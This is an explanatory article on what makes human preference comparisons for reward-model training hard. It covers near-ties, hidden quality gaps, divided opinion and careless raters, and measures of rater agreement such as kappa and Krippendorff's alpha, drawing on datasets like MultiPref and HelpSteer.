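# Human signals of difficulty in preference comparisons, and how well they agree

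## What makes a comparison hard and which signals are used to detect it

In a preference comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, then says which response is better. The prompt and its two responses together are called a preference pair. Developers of language models collect thousands of these judgments because they have no formula for a good answer but can usually find people who recognise one.

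In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sampled summaries of Reddit posts from several models and hired raters to choose between pairs of them. They used these choices to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. They then trained a summarising model to write text that scores highly.

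Comparison difficulty here means how hard it is to reach a judgment that the same rater, or another, could reproduce. Some pairs take only a moment to judge, but on others the same person may answer differently a few days later. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters rejudged pairs after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, though some of the mismatches may be shifts into or out of a tie rather than full reversals, since the scale included "about the same". Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one response much better.

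### Four causes of difficulty

A pair of responses is a near-tie when the quality gap, meaning the difference in underlying value between them, is close to zero. For most raters, this is true of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" as responses to "What is the capital of Australia?" Nobody observes the quality gap directly, which causes most of the trouble in this subject. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a real case, two ChatGPT answers with almost the same content, to illustrate how noisy preference data can be. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) offers some statistical support. Across pairs of models with plenty of judgments, raters declared a tie in a median of 11.4% of comparisons, but in 21.1% where the margin, meaning the preference for one model over the other, was 0.1 or less. The correlation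 between tie rate and margin was −0.575. Because these figures describe pairs of models, they show that ties are more common when two models are well matched, but not that any single tied pair of responses is a true near-tie.

A large difference in quality can be a hidden gap, one that raters can't see without checking facts. If a user asks how a pension scheme works and gets two 600-word answers, one of which gives the wrong withdrawal age in its ninth paragraph, a rater has to know the rule or look it up to catch the error. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built such pairs by having a model write two long factual responses to each prompt and then planting factual errors in one of them by hand. Three non-expert raters judged the whole set. They called 18% of the comparisons ties, and in the rest they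 chose the response without planted errors 76.83% of the time. Since one response in every pair was better, raters who called a tie had either missed the gap or thought it too small to matter. The researchers expect the same problem with code and mathematics, where a rater who cannot follow the content falls back on writing style.

Extra effort apparently helps people notice some differences they would otherwise miss. When the researchers on the Reddit project judged summaries themselves, they agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. However, some of this improvement may have come from settling on a shared standard during discussion.

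Raters can also disagree about a pair because their tastes differ, without any of them being confused. Suppose a user asks how to repot a fern, and one response has 40 words while the other has 400, with headings. Half the raters clearly prefer the short one and half clearly prefer the long one. Such divided opinion seems to be common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, on which raters had preferred opposite responses, and assigned causes by hand. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and outright errors in a response in only 14% and 24%. These shares overlap because one pair could have several causes. They are also rough. When three of the authors labelled 50 fresh pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the causes,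 corrected for chance, was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Still, the broad conclusion that taste and vague prompts influence over 75% of these disagreements leaves ample room for labelling error.

Raters can agree within each group while the groups disagree with each other. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. With only two raters per group, some of these reversals would occur by chance on near-ties. But a team that had hired only one group would have seen agreement on all the reversed pairs and classified them as easy.

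The last cause is an unclear prompt or criterion. "Tell me about Mercury" could get one response on the planet and one on the metal, and a rater has to guess which the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that underspecified prompts accounted for 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% of those in HelpSteer2. The rating instructions can be unclear as well. The guide for the Reddit summaries lists six qualities, including capturing the essence of the post and matching its style, with the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Two raters can therefore weigh accuracy against coverage differently while both following the guide. Adding a sentence to the prompt or the guide would settle these disagreements, but it wouldn't settle divided opinion, such as whether people like long answers.

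### The careless rater

All four causes are properties of the pair, but raters can also disagree because some of them are careless. If the two responses about Australia were "Canberra" and "Sydney", and one rater in four clicked on "Sydney" without reading, the record would show a three-to-one split on an easy pair.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked how raters read 1,000 preference pairs by blurring the text and revealing it only under the mouse pointer. They point out that a low share of words read can mean that the rater was careless or that one response was so plainly worse that reading on was pointless. The two are hard to tell apart from the reading record, and the study discarded only trials in which a rater had uncovered less than 10% of the words (1.9% of the total). Pay also matters, because these raters got a flat $3 for a tutorial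 and ten pairs, which rewards finishing quickly. Stiennon and colleagues instead paid by the hour, however many comparisons a rater completed.

Research on annotation in general makes a similar distinction between the person and the item. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) draw on a review of 132 publications and ten interviews to distinguish five sources of bad labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. They warn that these can look the same in the results but need different fixes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites an earlier list by Sandri and colleagues: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Neither list includes near-ties, probably because a near-tie requires two items and most annotation tasks ask about one at a time.

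Dataset builders often do not separate the causes of difficulty. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped pairs with widely spread ratings, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. This filter removes pairs with hidden gaps along with those that divide opinion, even though a better-qualified rater could have made the pairs with hidden gaps usable.

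### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models mostly rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the quality gap into a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Here Δ is the quality of response A minus the quality of response B, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) is the probability that a rater chooses A. This probability is 50% at Δ = 0, 62% at Δ = 0.5, and 88% at Δ = 2. Two independent raters choose the same response with probability p² + (1−p)², which is 53% at Δ = 0.5 and 79% at Δ = 2.

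In training, the difference between the reward model's two scores stands in for Δ. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss for one pair as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the function above and the r's are the scores. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. It depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends the model because it "gives a simple loss", not because it accounts for every source of variation in preferences.

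Suppose the size of the gap Δ were the only thing that made a pair hard. As the gap shrank, raters would agree less often, report weaker preferences and lower confidence, and take longer to decide, as the usual models of decision time predict. The two responses would also tend to be more alike, since nearly identical texts are usually worth about the same. All five signals would measure Δ, each with its own noise, so sorting pairs by any of them would produce roughly the same order.

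Signals of difficulty can conflict when opinion is divided. Suppose half the raters see a gap of +2 and the other half see a gap of −2. The overall share for A is 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 12% = 50%, the same as for a gap of zero, so no number of single choices from anonymous raters can distinguish the two cases. Yet each rater, if asked again, would repeat their own choice 79% of the time, and would probably answer fast and report a strong preference. The pair would therefore look hard if judged by disagreement between raters, but easy if judged by preference strength, confidence or response time.

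When the gap between two responses is hidden, the signals can fail in two ways. Raters who miss the false withdrawal age and judge by style may all pick the same wrong response quickly and confidently, so no human signal reveals the difficulty. Raters who check the facts end up agreeing, with strong preferences, so the difficulty shows only in the long time they take. If the prompt is unclear, raters who notice the second reading will be slow and unsure, while the rest will behave as raters do when opinion is divided. Careless rating increases disagreement but shortens the time taken. Similarity between responses can also mislead, since two paragraphs about a drug can match word for word except for the dose.

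Some evidence suggests that the quality gap between responses is not the only thing that makes a comparison hard. Jha sorted the MultiPref pairs by the quality gap between the two models that wrote the responses. If the gap were the only cause, disagreement should fall as it widens, but expert and crowd majorities differed on 48.1% of pairs in the third with the smallest gaps and 51.4% in the third with the largest. This is suggestive at best, because the gap between two models is a crude stand-in for the gap between two particular responses, and the percentages depend on a rule for settling splits within each group. Outside preference comparison, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) uses rater disagreement and response time as measures of difficulty for 2,100 decisions in educational scoring, and describes them as "correlated but not redundant". Response time still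 varied with deliberation on decisions where all three raters agreed.

### Five signals and a model's estimate

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) treats agreement, stated strength and response time as proxies for preference strength, and describes such proxies as noisy and confounded. The table adds reported confidence, response similarity and model-estimated difficulty. Its last column lists what each signal could detect in principle, not how well it does so in practice.

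| Signal | What is recorded | When | Cost | Causes it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between raters | Choices of two or more raters on the same pair | After the last rater finishes | A full extra judgment for each extra rater | Near-ties, divided opinion, unclear prompts; hidden gaps if only some raters see them. Careless raters also raise it |
| Reported strength | How much better the preferred response is | With the choice | One more answer, or a finer scale | Near-ties; hidden gaps that leave raters seeing little difference |
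| Reported confidence | How sure the rater is that the choice is right | With the choice | One more answer | Near-ties; hidden gaps and unclear prompts, if the rater notices them |
| Annotation time | Time from display of the pair to submission, including reading | During the judgment | Almost nothing to log, more to clean | Near-ties; hidden gaps that raters work to find; unclear prompts that raters notice |
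| Response similarity | Overlap in wording, or closeness in meaning | Any time after the responses exist | Computation only | Near-ties between similar texts |
| Model-estimated difficulty | Model margin: the difference between the two scores | Any time after the responses exist | Training a reward model, or running a model judge | Near-ties; other causes only as far as the model's scores reflect them |

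Response similarity is the only one of the five signals that doesn't require raters. Software computes it from the text of the responses, so it is available before anyone is hired, but it cannot show whether a rater misread the prompt or was tired.

The effort needed to collect a signal affects whether a dataset includes it. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, which left most of their data without a measure of disagreement. Kaufmann and colleagues note that asking raters how strongly they prefer an option takes extra effort from them, while recording response time takes almost none. But response time also depends on how fast a person works and how complex the task is, so their method ranks times only within similar groups, such as the judgments of a single rater.

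An existing model can estimate the difficulty of a comparison without raters. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored by a language model, and treats the pairs with the smallest score gaps as the most difficult. In one easy pair, the prompt asked for the reply "OK". The response that complied scored 10, and one that said "Sure, I can do that" and offered further help scored 2. Such a gap reflects only one scorer's view. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between standard reward models' scores for two responses is about as large when raters are divided as when they agree.

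### The datasets

Much of the evidence on how these signals relate comes from a few datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 preference pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two people screened for expertise. The raters could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or clear, and the data include their response times.

For most pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the strength of their preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero because the team wanted raters to look harder at small differences instead of choosing neither.

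HelpSteer3 uses the same scale and number of raters on 40,476 pairs. It adds science, programming and 13 languages besides English, with raters who had to show a relevant degree, work experience or fluency.

Stiennon and colleagues' TL;DR comparisons contain 64,832 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters used a nine-point scale to indicate how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Most pairs have a single rater.

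The two HelpSteer datasets were filtered, so a correlation between signals in the filtered data describes the easier part of what the raters saw. For HelpSteer2, the team kept the three most similar ratings on each pair, removed the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart, and left out of training the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rating rounded to zero. That last group includes pairs rated −1, −1 and 1, which the team counted as low-confidence preferences although raters had been asked for strength of preference.

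## Measuring agreement between raters on a single pair

When two raters judge the same preference pairs, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which they prefer the same response. Suppose they score ten pairs from −2 (the first response is clearly better) to 2 (the second is clearly better), with 0 for a tie:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
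| Rater 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

They prefer opposite responses only on pairs 6 and 7, so their agreement is 80%. That flatters them a little, because two people clicking at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

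κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if the raters chose independently but each still picked the first and second responses at the same rates. Here each rater prefers the second response on six pairs and the first on four, so Pe = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and κ = 0.28/0.48 = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

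That calculation ignores how strong the preferences were. If every score counts as its own category, the raters match on only five pairs and kappa drops to 0.32, because the formula punishes 2 against 1 as harshly as 2 against −2. Quadratically weighted kappa instead charges each mismatch the square of its distance:

κw = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

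The squared differences in the table add up to 11, so the observed mean is 1.1. Matching every score from rater 1 with every score from rater 2 gives an expected mean of 4.46, so κw = 1 − 1.1/4.46 = 0.75. Some versions, such as the one in *TripleGrader* (2026), a platform on which several people grade the same items, first divide each squared difference by the square of the scale's length, but this divisor cancels out of the ratio.

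Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. To get De, you pool all the ratings and compare each with every other, regardless of who gave them. With squared differences, De here is 4.69 and α is 0.77. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits preference datasets, where each rater sees only a small part of the data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, preferred Cohen's kappa because any two of their roughly 1,000 raters seldom judged the same items. That's an odd reason, since alpha works in exactly this situation. Cohen's kappa then has to treat hundreds of people as one "first rater", so Pe no longer reflects any individual's rating habits.

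The same twenty scores have now produced 0.32, 0.58, 0.75 and 0.77, so a published coefficient means little without its scale and weighting.

When raters must choose one of two options and each side wins about half the time, chance agreement (Pe) is 0.5 and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, and their alpha was 0.118, close to the 0.12 this formula gives. *Aligned Machine* (2026), which studied similarity judgments rather than response preferences, attributes its low kappa to high chance agreement caused by balanced choices. Chance agreement of 50% is high compared with a scale of many options, but it is the lowest possible with two.

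The shortcut fails if the analysis treats each response as a separate category instead of labelling the two sides "first" and "second". Chance agreement then falls almost to zero, so 72% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.72. *PriorProof* (2026), which had three raters compare mathematical proofs, warns against this mistake.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Two raters can correlate perfectly without ever giving the same score, because Pearson's correlation is unaffected by differences in their means or spreads. For example, a rater who only uses −3 and 3 correlates perfectly with one who picks the same responses but only uses −1 and 1.

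Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem while auditing their own benchmark. Three Bangla speakers rated from 1 to 5 how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings of individual outputs rather than preference comparisons. The researchers had first described the correlations between raters, which were 0.17 or 0.18, as "low but positive agreement". But the raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The ordinal version of alpha, which is lowered by such differences, was 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.039. For one pair of raters, the correlation was 0.166 and alpha was −0.109.

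Alpha isn't always the right choice. Someone who only wants to rank items may not care that one rater is generous, and could subtract each rater's average first. That would leave the correlation of 0.17, which is still very weak. But Sadab and Sakhawat found that differences between the raters' averages accounted for 22.1% of the total variation in scores, compared with 0.7% for differences between the models that produced the emojis. Correlation ignores differences in raters' averages, so anyone who treated it as a measure of agreement would have missed them.

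### From a dataset to a single pair

All these coefficients describe a dataset as a whole. In the worked table, the kappa of 0.58 covers both pair 1, where the raters confidently preferred the same response, and pair 6, where they preferred opposite ones. Kappa also depends on which pairs are included. The three raters in *PriorProof* had a kappa of 0.750 on 12 pairs chosen to check expected behaviour and 0.476 on 64 pairs from a broader sample.

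A measure of comparison difficulty needs a number for each pair. The most direct is the vote share s, the fraction of raters who prefer the first response. A share near 0.5 marks a hard pair, and a share near 0 or 1 an easy one. Vote entropy turns this into a score that peaks at an even split:

H = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

The entropy of the votes, in bits, is 0 when the raters are unanimous, 0.81 when they split three to one, and 1 when they split evenly. Unanimity is a cruder measure because it records only whether anyone dissented.

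With three raters and no ties, the vote is either 3–0 or 2–1, so all of these measures sort the pairs into the same two groups. With more raters, entropy and the distance of the vote share from 0.5 still rank pairs in the same order if every pair has the same number of votes.

Ties complicate this. If all four raters declare a tie, the entropy over the three options is zero, just as for a unanimous preference. The verdict is perfectly reproducible as long as ties are allowed, but picking a winner is about as hard as it can be. Counting a tie as half a vote for each response gives each a share of 0.5, but so does a split in which two raters clearly prefer one response and two clearly prefer the other.

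### How little a few votes reveal

Suppose a fraction p of all potential raters would prefer the first response. Three raters drawn at random are unanimous with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. The table compares this with the probability for five raters and gives the number of votes needed to tell the split from an even one.

| True split | Three raters unanimous | Five raters unanimous | Votes needed to tell it from 50/50 |
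|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 6% | – |
| 70/30 | 37% | 17% | about 66 |
| 90/10 | 73% | 59% | about 17 |

The last column uses the formula n ≈ 2.63/δ² from *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, where δ is the distance of p from one half. That many votes give a 90% chance of detecting the imbalance, using a test with a 5% false positive rate. The formula is meant for comparing two models over many prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated votes on one pair, provided that the votes are independent and ties are excluded. By a similar calculation, it takes about 40 votes to tell a 70/30 split from a 90/10 split. Telling a 55/45 split from an even one takes over 1,000, so in practice nobody can establish that opinion on a pair is exactly balanced.

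Most preference datasets have between one and five votes per pair. If the three splits in the table were equally common, 19% of pairs with a 3–0 vote would have a true split of 50/50, and 16% of pairs with a 2–1 vote would have a true split of 90/10. A 3–0 vote is therefore weak evidence that a pair is easy, and the noise from having so few votes also lowers the correlation between agreement and any other signal.

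Unanimity is hard to compare between pairs with different numbers of raters. A pair on which 90% of raters would prefer the same response is less likely to get a unanimous vote from five raters than from three, though it is no harder. One remedy is to calculate the share of all possible two-rater combinations that agree. With a votes for one response, b for the other and n in total, this share is [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]. Its expected value doesn't depend on n if n was fixed in advance. It wasn't fixed for the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, where Wang and colleagues added two raters only if the first three differed by more than two points, so every sample with five ratings was one on which the first three raters had already disagreed.

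### Agreement in practice

On the Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 65% of the time when they compared two samples from a single model that they had already trained against the reward model. They agreed 80% of the time when they compared a sample from a model trained only to imitate human summaries with the summary written by the post's own author. Two samples from one model will often be about equally good, and a human-written summary usually differs more from a model's attempt. These models date from 2020, so the percentages are out of date, but the source of the responses should still affect how hard they are to compare.

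The hired raters' agreement with the researchers ranged more widely, from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. The range therefore reflects both the difficulty of the pairs and the skill of the raters.

A few pairs in this dataset have far more votes than usual. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two with 22 votes each. Raters split 11–11 on one pair, where the writer asks in both summaries whether to revisit childhood places or go somewhere new on a road trip across the US, and in the second also asks about the best route. In the other pair, both summaries describe a relationship with a married man who lives with his wife. All 22 raters preferred the summary that clearly states that he is separated and that the writer's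 friends don't support her. The other is muddled and ends with a plea for help.

The second vote suggests that the true share for the clear summary is probably above 85%. The first leaves more doubt, since an 11–11 vote is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Gooding and Mansoor interpret agreement mainly as a sign of the quality gap, so on their interpretation the road-trip summaries are close in quality. That's plausible, but some raters may have clearly liked the extra question and others may have found it a distraction. Another thousand votes would not show which explanation is right, because a near-tie and an evenly divided public produce the same vote share.

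Expert raters often disagree too. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports. Three experts from a group of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair of reports. Any two of the three agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the correction for chance agreement to three or more raters, was 0.428.

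Agreement was higher on topics where readers can check claims. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The researchers had screened out reports with obvious faults and kept the best two for each question, so the pairs were deliberately hard to compare. But they also sent pairs that failed an audit to new raters, which probably made the final data look somewhat more consistent.

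Two experts' judgments of the same pair differed roughly 29% of the time. The paper mistakenly describes this figure as the share of pairs on which experts disagree. At least one expert dissented on 42.2% of the pairs.

Very different sets of pairs could produce these results. If opinion on every pair were split 83/17, three raters would be unanimous about 58% of the time. They would also be unanimous about 58% of the time if 56% of the pairs were coin tosses and everyone agreed on the other 44%. Two raters would agree 72% of the time in both cases. With three votes per pair, the votes alone cannot distinguish the two cases, however many pairs the dataset has.

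Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model that learns from their labels. A perfect model would indeed match the majority label only about 72% of the time in the coin-toss case, but it could reach 92% in the 83/17 case. Agreement between two people is not a ceiling in general. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority vote of the persuasiveness raters 72.0% of the time, although the raters matched one another only 56.0% of the time.

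An outside judge can help distinguish the two cases. In the 83/17 case, the majority vote of three raters would agree with a fourth person about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. With coin tosses, taking a majority would not increase agreement. The raters of the Reddit summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Most of the disagreement therefore apparently came from pairs on which raters leaned one way, rather than from pairs with no better response. This evidence is weak, though, because their other agreement figures have margins of two to four points.

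Agreement falls further when the question is about feelings. For *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle emotional conversations, three raters agreed on 57.6% of comparisons on average, and kappa between two raters ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. The two raters with the lowest kappa also differed most in age, sex and mental-health history, but three people are too few to tell whether those differences explain the low agreement.

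### Near-ties mixed with divided opinion

Zhang and colleagues tried to count the pairs on which raters really oppose each other. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was clear rather than slight. This leaves out pairs with only ties and slight preferences, many of which are probably near-ties. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are diverging. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred each rater's preference from the separate helpfulness scores the rater gave the two responses, counting a difference of one point as slight and two or more as clear. They also put back the pairs that the HelpSteer2 team had removed for high disagreement.

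The quadratically weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, but the lower kappa does not show that opinion is more divided in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs where each response had at least one rater who clearly preferred it. These pairs are the best candidates for divided opinion, and they make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

The remaining contested pairs, 28% of MultiPref and 9% of HelpSteer2, have a clear preference on one side and only slight ones on the other. Some may be near-ties on which one rater overreacted, and others may be pairs with a real gap that the dissenters partly missed. Pairs with only slight preferences in opposite directions don't count as contested, but they also lower kappa. A low kappa could come from many near-ties, fewer pairs with strong disagreement, or some of each.

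These rates also depend on the number of raters per pair, which is four in MultiPref. If every pair had a 90/10 split and nobody declared a tie, four raters would include at least one dissenter 34% of the time, compared with 27% for three raters and 41% for five. So part of the 39% could come from pairs on which nine in ten people agree, where a single unusual or careless rater is enough to produce a conflict. HelpSteer2's rate may be lower partly because many of its pairs had only three raters. Requiring a clear preference on both sides reduces this problem, because a dissenter with a slight preference no longer counts, but one careless click on "clearly better" still does.

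### Forced choices, ties and removed votes

The rules for collecting and cleaning votes can change measured agreement even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose a dataset has 80 clear pairs, on which two raters agree 90% of the time, and 20 near-ties. If the raters have to choose, they will agree on about half the near-ties, and overall agreement is 82%. Now suppose they can declare ties, and each does so on 60% of the near-ties and otherwise chooses at random. If a tie counts as a third answer, agreement is 81%. If the analyst drops every pair that either rater called a tie, agreement rises to 88%, mostly because this removes the hard pairs. Stiennon and colleagues used this last rule, so their percentages may understate how often people struggled to choose.

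Lv and colleagues forced raters to choose because ties in pilot studies had clustered on borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. Those pairs are no easier under forced choice, but a rater who would have declared a tie now casts a vote that may go either way. The difficulty then shows up only as disagreement between raters, so it would not be visible in data with one rater per pair.

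Raters also differ in how often they use a tie option. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, individual raters called between 0% and 25.7% of comparisons ties, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. The study suggests that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. But the lower agreement could be partly because someone who often declares ties will often fail to match people who rarely do.

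The rule for resolving splits can matter even more. Jha found that the two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so combining their ratings into one verdict requires a rule for about half the data. If every split within a group counts as a tie, the experts and crowdworkers prefer opposite responses on 2.5% of pairs. If the first response wins whenever either rater in a group preferred it, that figure rises to 29.8%.

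Removing votes changes measured agreement the most. For HelpSteer2's direct preference labels, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 before any cleaning. Removing outlying votes, and then pairs whose remaining votes were widely spread, raised it to 0.843. For example, a pair with votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 lost the −3 and was then excluded because the remaining votes still spanned four points. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised kappa to 0.878, partly because removing the middle of the scale increases the disagreement expected by chance.

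The team presents the first jump as evidence that removing outlying votes improves agreement, but removing them would raise agreement even if the votes were random. If five people toss coins, at least three must match, so keeping the three most similar results always gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale used here, but it is still present. The 0.843 therefore measures how alike the remaining votes are, while the 0.489 is a better guide to how often a new rater would agree with an existing one. The kappa of 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3 also describes released pairs, after they had dropped those with widely spread ratings.

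Better instructions can also raise agreement, but published figures seldom separate their effect from that of discarding ratings. For HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which score one response at a time, Wang and colleagues report that kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after improvements. They clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, but they also kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each response and removed raters who often disagreed with others. Finally, they filtered out widely spread ratings, which raised kappa to 0.791. By then, the team and its vendor had excluded about half of all annotations.

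## Asking raters how strong and how certain their preference is

A vote records only which response a rater prefers. Dataset builders can also ask raters "How much better is it?" to get the strength of the preference, or "How sure are you?" to get their confidence in it.

The strength of a rater's preference can differ from their certainty about it. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets the same recipe twice, once with "flour" misspelled. A rater can be certain that the clean version is better and still think it only slightly better. If a user instead asks which wire in a British plug is live, one response might give brown and the other blue. The difference is huge because the wrong answer could kill someone, but a rater who only half remembers the colours can't be sure which response is correct.

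| | Sure of the choice | Unsure of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Large difference | One response answers the question and the other is gibberish | Brown wire or blue wire, half remembered |
| Small difference | The same recipe with and without a typo | Two decent summaries of the same article |

A rater's uncertainty can also affect the strength they report. Suppose a response with the right wire colour is worth 3 points more than one with the wrong colour, and a rater is 60% sure that brown is right. If the rater assumes brown is right and reports the size of the difference, they will answer 3, or "much better". If they average over both possibilities, they will get 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, which is closer to "slightly better". The wording of the HelpSteer option "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" allows either interpretation.

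Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the two ideas in a version of the Bradley–Terry model. They divide the quality gap Δ by a noise level q that depends on the prompt:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/q))

A gap of 1 with q = 0.5 and a gap of 4 with q = 2 both give Δ/q = 2, so raters choose A 88% of the time in both cases. We can't distinguish these cases from plain votes, however many we collect. If raters could report strength and confidence accurately, strength would correspond to Δ and confidence to Δ/q. In this model, agreement between raters depends on Δ/q, so it should follow confidence more closely than strength.

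### The scales in use

Most preference datasets record how strong a rater's preference is. Two of the studies here, the Reddit summary project and *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), asked raters how confident they were instead. *PADMÉ* had people compare transcripts of customer-service agents as part of a study of how well language models grade such agents.

| Data | Question | Answers besides the direction | Tie allowed |
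|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Strength | Slight, clear | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | Strength | Slightly better, better, much better | No |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Strength | Slightly better, much better | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Confidence | Nine-point scale that also gives the direction | Yes |
| Chang and colleagues | Confidence | Guess, leaning, certain | No |

"Slightly better" doesn't mean the same thing on all of these scales. A HelpSteer rater can choose plain "better" for a middling difference, while a rater with only two levels must choose the one above or below it, so the shares of slight preferences in different datasets aren't directly comparable.

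The nine-point scale for Reddit summaries records in a single answer which summary a rater prefers and how confident they are, but not how much better that summary is. A rater who is certain of their preference because the other summary has a one-word typo would presumably mark the same end of the scale as one comparing a good summary with gibberish.

Chang and colleagues required raters to pick one of two transcripts, but told them to enter the lowest confidence if the two were hard to choose between. This partly fixes the weakness of forced choice, because even a single rater can mark a near-tie as a guess.

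HelpSteer raters could also choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues removed every pair for which even one rater chose this option. These pairs may have been hard to judge, but they don't appear in the released data.

Some evidence suggests that reported strength reflects how different in quality the responses seem to raters. In HelpSteer2, raters scored the helpfulness of each response out of five before stating a preference. Across about 9,100 pairs, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the average preference and the difference in helpfulness. This is very high, but both measures came from the same raters in the same sitting, and outlying ratings had been removed, so it mostly shows that people answered consistently.

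The preference question also revealed differences that the helpfulness scores did not show. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference on 45.5% of pairs. A five-point scale for single responses has to cover everything from useless to excellent, so two responses can easily get the same score without being equally good.

### When raters use the same scale differently

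Some raters call every difference "much better" and others hardly ever do. Khorasani and colleagues describe a standard model of such answers, in which a rater perceives the gap between two options with some noise and reports the category it falls into. Their version gives all raters the same boundaries between categories, but real raters probably have their own. If one person switches from "slightly better" to "better" at a gap of 1 and another at a gap of 2, they will give different answers when both perceive a gap of 1.5.

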